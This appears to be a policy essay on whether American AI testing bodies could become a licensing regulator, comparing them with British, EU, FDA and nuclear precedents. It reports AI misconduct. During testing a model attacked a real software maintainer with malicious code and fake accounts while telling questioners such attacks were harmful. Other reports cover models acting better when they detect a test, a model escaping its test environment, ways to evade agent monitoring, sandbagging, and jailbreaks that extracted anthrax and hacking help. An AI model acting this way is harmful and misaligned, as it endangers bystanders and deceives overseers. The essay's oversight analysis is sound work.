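The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department.

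| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million to $15 million | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | More than 140, of whom 71 work in the two units for compliance and model safety | Part of the European Commission's | Can restrict or recall a model after release |

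The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the European ones from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Estimates of the American budget differ in whether they include a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million government loan, and by that estimate the British institute has almost six times as much funding as the American center.

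The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the president's AI plan. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overhead, so $15 million would pay for 43 people, with nothing left for computers. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Even the $84 million would not cover licensing, which is not in the plan. An agency that had to defend its license refusals in court would also need inspectors, lawyers and hearing officers.

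The British institute pays staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its staff left multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". That has worked for about a hundred people, but a licensing agency would also need some of them to stay for years.

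CAISSI has good people too, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but it has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this will bring the center more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

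### What the testers can see

By May 2026 the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can learn what the model could do if someone got around those safeguards. For subjects such as biology and nuclear weapons, the center can draw on a task force that NIST says includes the NSA and ten national laboratories.

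This access is useful, but it depends on the developers' goodwill. The British institute does not learn how companies train their top models. By contrast, a drug company must give the FDA full reports of its trials and manufacturing methods before it can sell a drug.

The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models without relying on developers' goodwill. But these powers are four months old, and the Commission may have too few staff to use them well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two units responsible for this would have about 111 people after next year's hiring, including some who also do other work.

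The British institute has used its access to find major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its researchers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They also extracted a recipe for anthrax from another model by sending it thousands of automated prompts. Developers then try to fix the faults. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with several discoveries and the American center with none. The American center may have reported its discoveries privately, so this is only weak evidence that it tests less well.

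A tester that finds serious gaps in every model has not yet shown that it can make licensing decisions, because an agency that refused a license over any serious gap would refuse every model. To decide, the agency would have to estimate how much each gap adds to the danger, which depends on who would use it, what else they would need, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

### Computing power and speed

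A model often does better if it can work on a problem for longer, which costs more. In July the British institute warned that cheap tests may therefore understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP's $84 million budget for the American center implies less than $6 million for computing. A criminal group probably couldn't outspend that, but a hostile government could, and the center's tests would not show what that government could do with the model.

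Officials also have little time to review a model. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 gave them 90 days with a model, and the final version gives them up to 30. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that the change would let companies take part without delaying releases. The British institute showed that a quick review is possible when it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

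The FDA usually takes about ten months to review a new drug, and it only reviews trials that the company spent years running. An AI agency could also make developers run the long tests, then repeat a sample of them itself. That would save the agency time, but relying on a company's own inspections has risks. The US nuclear regulator did so at the Davis-Besse plant, where serious corrosion of the reactor went undetected for years.

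### Why a model is harder to test than a drug

In a drug trial, researchers test a fixed dose of a fixed chemical against an outcome chosen in advance. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a license that depends on such experiments. But an AI model has no single dose or purpose. People use it to write poems, run companies and search for flaws in software, so a test of one use may reveal little about the others.

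Rare failures are also hard to catch. Suppose a safeguard fails at random once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, while a criminal who sends 20,000 automated prompts has about an 86 percent chance of getting past the safeguard at least once. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would cover only one kind of request.

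An AI model can change after an agency approves it. The developer updates it, customers connect it to new tools, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it. Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve a medical device's planned software changes in advance, which addresses a smaller version of this problem. This works if the maker can predict what the changes will do, but AI developers often can't.

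Finally, developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions. In July, NIST started a program that grades models on data the agency keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the questions secret makes it less likely that a model has memorized the answers, but a model can still recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

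Two earlier studies of the FDA focused on what a regulator needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended that regulators examine models throughout their lives and require developers to prove safety. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argued that the FDA's control over market entry had also produced knowledge, because companies must generate evidence before they can sell. The British experience supports that argument, since testers there do not know how companies train their models and companies do not have to tell them.

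Some of the difficulties have shrunk since then. Carpenter and Ezell emphasized how uncertain AI's harms were, but hacking ability, at least, is now easier to measure. The British institute times models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that usually takes a skilled person 20 hours. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster. Chemistry tests are also improving. In October, Scale AI released a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge chemical risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. There is still no comparable test for whether a model would escape its developer's control.

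### When the test itself does harm

Testing an AI model can involve people who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, don't know they are part of a test. In July 2026 the British institute ran a hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted.

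The researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and it attacked just as often. When they asked about such attacks separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an examiner who relied on questions would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when they notice a test.

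Other testers have had similar accidents. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet, according to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. An agency could cut its test computers off from the internet, but it would learn less about how a model behaves online. A realistic imitation of the internet is probably the best compromise, though a model that detected the imitation might behave differently.

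The agency would therefore need safety rules for its own laboratory, and another body to enforce them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both ran reactors and judged their safety.

### The dispute over who should run American tests

In the spring of 2026, Commerce Department officials and national security aides fought over who would test AI models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* quotes one person calling it a "knife fight". Commerce resisted a proposal for a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The June order gave the NSA, which uses classified tests, the main role in judging models' hacking ability. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still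 assigns unclassified evaluations to the civilian center.

The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers, but it has no special knowledge of biology. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, argued in Defense One (2026) that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. There is also a reason to keep tests secret, since a published test could end up in a model's training data or help an attacker.

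It also gets less outside scrutiny than the FDA. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the rules for voluntary testing in August but had not published them a month later. The group Protect Democracy has criticized the secrecy, and Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports a lawsuit against several agencies.

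The NSA is also a customer. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA has been using Mythos experimentally to test American military defenses and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool may judge its dangers too leniently, or may want to keep it from everyone else. The civilian center also has a conflict of interest, because its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

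A civilian tester's main advantage is that it can publish. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban was partial at first, since the center still released assessments of two Chinese models that came out that summer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing and work alongside the NSA. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

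Liu suggests having government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's tests. They have secure buildings and would take no money from the developers. This would be a cheap way to catch technical mistakes, but these centers depend on the Defense Department for contracts, and the public still would not see the results.

### Experts outside the government

A government with too few experts could let private auditors do most of the work. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have required developers to show licensed auditors unredacted records, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Officials could have ordered another audit after a serious incident, but developers would not have had to follow the auditors' advice.

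The developer would choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A similar arrangement failed in aviation when the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An agency could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers, though it would still need experts who could tell a good audit from a bad one. The auditors would answer to the public only if the agency could revoke their licenses.

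Assessors embedded in a company see more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

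This kind of access has already exposed a problem. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

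Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot end the arrangement, whereas voters have no influence over METR and a developer can let its agreement lapse. Congress could keep most of the benefit by requiring that developers admit assessors and that the agency receive an unredacted copy of every report.

The leading companies have proposed a shared body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which would bring expertise and discipline together. The companies could pay market salaries, and their engineers would know what to look for. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities created a similar institute to inspect one another's plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in where the institute failed.

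FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one controls it. A similar body for AI developers might have six members, and the largest could dominate it or use its rules against a new competitor. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without discovering his fraud. FINRA is formally accountable to the public through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision to force a firm out of business. An AI body with the power to block a release would probably need the same supervision, so the government would again need its own experts.

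### How the FDA and the nuclear regulators learned

The FDA grew out of a government chemistry bureau. Harvey Wiley, the bureau's chief chemist from 1883, began feeding food preservatives to volunteers in 1902 to study their effects. By 1938, when Congress required proof of safety before sale, the agency had decades of experience with chemicals but little with clinical trials. After Congress also required proof of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA had to ask the National Academy of Sciences to help review the drugs already on sale. It did not publish detailed rules on what counts as a well-controlled study until 1970, 32 years after it began reviewing drugs before sale.

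The Atomic Energy Commission started with much more knowledge than an agency judging AI models would. It inherited scientists from the wartime bomb project, ran its own reactors, and had a committee of safety experts by 1947. In 1954 engineers deliberately destroyed a small reactor in the Idaho desert to see how it would fail. Yet the first full estimate of the odds of a reactor accident came only in 1975, eighteen years after the country's first large civilian nuclear plant opened. Reviewers then found that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

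The commission knew how to build reactors but did not know how to estimate their risks, which is a reason to doubt that hiring engineers from AI companies would be enough. The FDA's history is more encouraging. Because the agency could refuse drugs, companies had to produce evidence, and the agency learned from it. An AI agency might learn the same way. It would have to learn much faster, though the British institute has already made a lot of progress in three years.

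### Results that would show an agency was ready

An agency could prove its skill before it had the power to refuse licenses. Independent researchers could prepare a set of models, hide a dangerous ability in some of them, and ask the agency to find which. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the British institute and elsewhere, describes a small test of this kind with five models. The team looking for hidden abilities could not reliably tell the deceptive models from the honest ones.

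A convincing test would need to be larger. An agency that caught all ten dangerous models in a test could still be missing as many as 26 percent of such models, at 95 percent confidence. If it caught all thirty in a larger test, that upper limit would fall to about 10 percent. The test should also include harmless models, because an agency that rejected every model would catch all the dangerous ones.

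The agency should also test its predictions about real models. Before each release, it could deposit a sealed forecast of what the model would let an unskilled person do, then publish it six months later alongside what outsiders had discovered. Two teams working independently should reach similar estimates for the same model. If their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, the decision to refuse a license would depend on which team assessed the model.

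The agency should also be able to justify a refusal with reasons that outside specialists with security clearances find sound, and to summarize those reasons clearly enough for the developer to answer them. Congress could require all these results before letting the agency refuse a license, starting with hacking, where the tests are furthest along.
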